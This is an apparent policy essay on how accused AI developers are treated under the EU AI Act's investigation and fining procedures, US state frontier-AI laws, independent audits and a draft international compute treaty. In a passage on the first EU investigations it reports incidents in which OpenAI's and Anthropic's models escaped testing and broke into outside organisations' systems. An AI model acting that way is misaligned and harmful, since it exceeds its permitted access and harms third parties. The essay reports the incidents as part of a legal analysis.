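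A case usually starts with a request for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines for false answers. If the replies are insufficient, *Article 92* in the European Commission's online edition of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to test the model itself. The office may also test a model to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

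*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for these tests, lets the European Commission demand source code, model weights and any access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off software that would log what the examiners do. This keeps the developer from learning the test, but it also means the developer can't reconstruct the test from its own records if it later disputes the result.

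The Commission may appoint outside experts, and it must consider whether they have worked for the developer or a competitor in at least the previous 12 months. A developer can object to an expert, but the regulation provides for dismissal in response only if the developer proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not qualify. This is hard to do when the developer knows little about the expert's affairs.

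Accusations can also come from outside the AI Office. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other companies' models. If such a company's complaint led to the case, the Commission must hear from that company before closing the case.

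### The chance to answer

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. The Commission may ignore late evidence, but it can extend the deadline if the developer gives good reasons in time. Larch would have needed an extension of several months to obtain the results that cleared it.

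The developer can see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. It then gets every document the findings mention, with other parties' secrets removed. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts hired by the developer can generally read the other documents in full if they promise not to pass them on. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from these outside advisers, and it does not disclose its own internal papers.

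This arrangement protects an accused developer better than Britain's special advocates do, because the developer chooses the outside experts who see the unredacted documents and can include an engineer. But its own employees still cannot see those documents. The experts have one week to ask for a version they can show the employees, and the Commission grants such requests only in exceptional cases.

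An accusation can also come long after the event. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and every information request or other step in the investigation restarts that period. The overall limit is ten years, plus any time the case spends in court. An honest developer that deletes its logs after 30 days, as Larch did, might therefore have to explain a training run from several years earlier without them.

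### Fines and the courts

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. For OpenAI, ZDFheute's *Künstliche Intelligenz* puts 3% at slightly under €400 million on the company's 2025 figures. The €15 million maximum applies to developers with a turnover below €500 million, and would be 30% of annual turnover for a laboratory with a turnover of €50 million. Fines must be proportionate, so such a laboratory should rarely face the maximum, but a mistaken fine could still harm it more than a large company.

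The fine model assumes that a cheating developer has a 0.50 probability of being fined and an honest one has a 0.06 probability. At those rates, a fine of 3% of turnover deters cheating only if the net gain from cheating is below 1.32% of turnover. An honest developer would lose 0.18% of turnover on average. Large developers can easily bear that risk, but the fine alone would not deter a company that expected to gain a big lead by breaking the rules.

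The Commission must also find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. This should protect a careful developer whose agent did something nobody could have foreseen, although the Commission is the first to judge how much care was enough. Neither Article 101 nor the implementing regulation specifies how certain the Commission must be. In competition cases, EU courts give the accused company the benefit of the doubt, and they would probably do the same here.

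A fined developer can sue in the EU's courts, normally within two months. The judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine, so they can correct a mistake without sending the case back. The risk of an increase discourages hopeless appeals, somewhat as the appeal fees discussed earlier do. It also discourages appeals by innocent developers that expect to lose, though the courts have rarely increased fines in competition cases.

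An appeal does not automatically suspend the fine. The developer has to ask a court to suspend it, and if the court agrees, the implementing regulation pauses the time limit for collecting the money. In competition cases, companies can usually provide a bank guarantee instead of paying while they appeal.

Court appeals can take many years. In May 2009 the Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion for abusing its market power. The General Court upheld the fine in 2014, the Court of Justice sent the case back in 2017, and the General Court cancelled the fine in January 2022. In 2023 the Commission fined Intel €376 million for part of the same conduct. Intel could afford to wait for its money, but an AI model kept off the market for that long would be obsolete.

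### Orders that come before a fine

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with particular duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall its model. A developer that refuses can be fined. More severe measures do not require stronger evidence. The Commission can ask for risk reduction only when its tests have raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but a request for withdrawal need only be necessary and appropriate.

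The AI Office may first hold talks with the developer, though it doesn't have to. If the developer offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and end the matter. An innocent developer might make such a promise to avoid a long investigation, as with the settlements discussed earlier.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence points to a violation at first sight. The regulation sets no maximum length for such an order. Developers get access to the file only from the preliminary findings onward, so a developer might be shut out of the European market months before it could read the evidence.

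The technology industry association CCIA Europe opposed this power while the regulation was still a draft. Its *Consultation Response to AI Office Consultation on Detailed Arrangements* (2026) argued that the power went beyond the AI Act and that the Commission should drop it. If the power stayed, the association wanted a right to a hearing and a requirement for evidence of a "direct and immediate" risk. The final version keeps the power and adds neither condition to that article.

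Developers may still have a right to a hearing under an older law on product safety checks. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) requires authorities to state the exact grounds for any measure and give the company at least ten working days to respond. In urgent cases they can act first, but they must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the measure promptly. The AI Act extends these rights to providers of general-purpose models, in a provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*. These rights presumably cover interim orders too, although CCIA Europe's request suggests the industry did not want to rely on that.

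Judges can review all of these decisions, but they have less power over orders than over fines. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* confirms that the courts' unlimited jurisdiction concerns penalties. Judges can annul an unlawful recall but can't replace it with a milder measure, and EU judges usually give the Commission some leeway on complex technical questions. A developer could therefore get a fuller review of a €15 million fine than of a recall that cost it much more.

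### What signing the Code of Practice changes

Signing the EU's Code of Practice gives a developer a detailed description of what the Commission expects, but not immunity. The description should reduce the risk of a wrongful finding caused by an unclear rule.

When the Commission sets a fine, it must take account of commitments the developer made under the Code, but Article 101 does not say that this always lowers the fine. A developer that had kept most of its commitments could cite them as evidence of care, but the Commission might hold a specific broken commitment against a developer. No fining decision has yet shown which effect is stronger.

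### The first investigations

The AI Office sent its first information requests in late August 2026. According to Mondaq, one group went to developers of advanced models and covered safety and security. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks.

The first serious test concerns the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models got into three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The Office then sent them formal requests. The companies replied on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

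In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The Commission had not sanctioned either company.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI denies that its models broke into other organisations' systems, but there is disagreement about whether the AI Act applies. The Act exempts some research, and lawyers Constantin cites argue that the exemption covers testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules do not apply during testing, but said that they do once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest another basis for applying the Act, which is that the incidents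 show the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research.

If the lawyers are right, a fine based on the escape itself would be wrongful even if the Commission had every fact correct. Judges could readily fix this mistake because it concerns the meaning of the law, not a technical measurement. A clear answer would also help developers that have not been accused, since all of them test models.

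Negligence may be harder to settle. KultureGeek reports that the Anthropic incidents happened after Irregular, an outside firm running tests for the company, gave the model real internet access through a configuration error. The Commission would have to decide whether Anthropic was careless in relying on Irregular or in failing to notice the problem sooner. Disclosing the incidents might count in Anthropic's favour, but Article 101 does not guarantee a lower fine for doing so.

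### American state laws

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 7 July 2026 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is an example of the newest American laws. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and a court can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that private individuals cannot sue under the Illinois law and that New York's RAISE Act has the same penalty structure. California's SB 53 sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can bring a case under that law as well.

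A developer accused under these laws has the ordinary rights of a civil defendant. It can demand documents, question witnesses and appeal. The state usually has to prove that a violation is more likely than not, a weaker standard than some of the earlier proposals would require. But the developer owes nothing until it loses, and it can usually postpone payment during an appeal by posting a bond.

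| | EU fine | EU interim order | State penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | European Commission | European Commission | A court, after the attorney general sues |
| What they must find | An intentional or negligent violation | A violation at first sight and an urgent risk of serious damage | A violation, usually on the balance of probabilities |
| Right to reply | At least 21 days | At least 10 working days, or after the order if urgent | Full civil proceedings |
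| Heaviest penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Model kept off the EU market | California: $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois: $1 million, then $3 million |
| Review | Judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine | Judges can annul the order | Appeal to a higher court |
| During the review | Applies unless a court suspends it | Applies unless a court suspends it | Developer can usually post a bond |

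These penalties are small for the companies. A wrongful $1 million fine would hardly affect whether a large developer stayed in the Illinois market. With the fine model's probabilities, a fine of that size would deter only violations worth less than $440,000 to the developer. But a developer can lose much more under other laws. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older rules, so the limit in SB 53 does not cap what the company could lose.

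McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that developers can also violate the Illinois law by failing to follow their own safety plans. The law could therefore lead to disputes like the one over OpenAI's framework. It bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance but, as Davis Wright Tremaine describe it, exempts statements made in good faith. A developer that misread its own plan in good faith might then escape a penalty for claiming to comply, but still face one for failing to comply.

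The state laws may leave less doubt about testing than EU law does. Illinois requires developers to have plans that address risks from internal use of their models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Illinois also tries to spare developers from conflicting rules. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes a process that lets officials accept compliance with equivalent federal requirements instead of the state's.

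### When the auditor is wrong

From 2028, Illinois will also require an annual independent audit of frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. California and New York have no such requirement. The auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explain every deviation, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it and send it to the attorney general.

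An auditor can't fine anybody, but a mistaken report could drive away an honest developer's customers and prompt a lawsuit. The developer may remove trade secrets and sensitive security information before publication, but McDermott's list of permitted redactions does not include findings the developer disputes. The developer would have a month to persuade the auditor to correct a mistake, and after that it could publish a reply next to the report. By the time a court rejected the finding, customers might have known about it for a year or more.

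As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would let private bodies certify AI models and give certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. A developer whose certificate was wrongly withdrawn would lose that defence, so it would need a way to challenge the withdrawal. AB 1405, another California bill introduced that year, would create a public register of AI auditors and let people report misconduct by them. That could discourage careless audits, but a complaint would not by itself correct a mistaken audit report.

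The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a disputed audit under it could not lead directly to a fine or court judgment. It would instead harm the developer's reputation. A right to answer the draft audit report before anyone else read it would therefore protect the developer better than an appeal months later.

### A treaty that has to act quickly

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues places an Executive Council above the technical body that coordinates restrictions and inspections. The United States and China would be its first members, and other powerful states might join later. The draft keeps the council small so that it can change the agreement quickly. The treaty would also rely heavily on American and Chinese intelligence, and would let the two countries make their own checks.

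A third country would therefore be subject to an agreement governed by the same states that supply much of the evidence. If the United States accused China, the accuser and the accused would be the council's two original members. Requiring both to agree would let either one block a finding against itself, but letting one act alone would leave the other with no protection from a mistake like the search of the Yinhe.

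Outside courts would offer little help. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states accept its authority, and neither the United States nor China has accepted it for disputes in general. An accused state's protection would therefore depend on the treaty's own terms for review, and a company would need its government to invoke them.

How quickly the treaty must work depends on how many chips a suspect has. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and bars anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored sites. Suppose each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40% of its theoretical maximum.

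| Hidden H100 chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 16 | about 5 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 3 days |

A run on 1,000 chips would leave time for the EU's ten working days before it crossed the limit. With 10,000 chips, the council would have to act within hours or days. The council would also have less time if nobody noticed the run until after it had started.

Even then, a review could come after the order, as it does under the EU's product safety rules. If the council halted the chips at once and heard the accused state within a few days, an honest state would lose only those days of computing.

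That works only for steps the council can reverse. The draft's enforcement measures range from sanctions and visa bans to disrupting the development of superintelligence if necessary. If disruption meant damaging a data centre, no later review could undo the damage. The accused state would need an independent review before the attack, or at least an offer to let inspectors in immediately. A state hiding a training run might use the offer to gain time, so inspectors would have to be able to switch off the chips as soon as they arrived.

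### What the texts leave open

The EU rules do little to repair the reputation of a developer that the Commission clears. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission must issue a decision when it drops a case, but it does not have to publish that decision. It can also later reopen the case if, for example, the information behind the decision was incomplete or the model's risks have changed significantly.

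Compensation is also uncertain. The implementing regulation provides none to a developer that wins, so the developer would have to sue the EU under the EU's general rules on damages, which are hard to satisfy. In 2001 the Commission blocked the French company Schneider Electric's takeover of its rival Legrand. The General Court annulled the decision in 2002, and Schneider, which had to sell Legrand, claimed about €1.7 billion in damages. In 2009 the Court of Justice rejected nearly all of the claim, allowing only the cost of taking part in a second review of the takeover. In American courts, a developer that wins usually still pays its own lawyers.

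Several regulators can also punish the same developer. If the EU, California, New York and Illinois each had an independent 2% chance of wrongly sanctioning an honest developer in a given year, the developer would have a nearly 8% chance of at least one wrongful sanction. If all four relied on the same audit, that chance would be lower, but a single error could bring four penalties. In cartel cases, EU courts have held that the Commission need not deduct fines a company has already paid in other countries.

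The Commission's new procedure also includes no check on its own accuracy. The Commission does not have to re-examine a sample of closed cases or test its methods on models known to comply. For now, developers will have to judge the system mainly by how the Commission handles the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.
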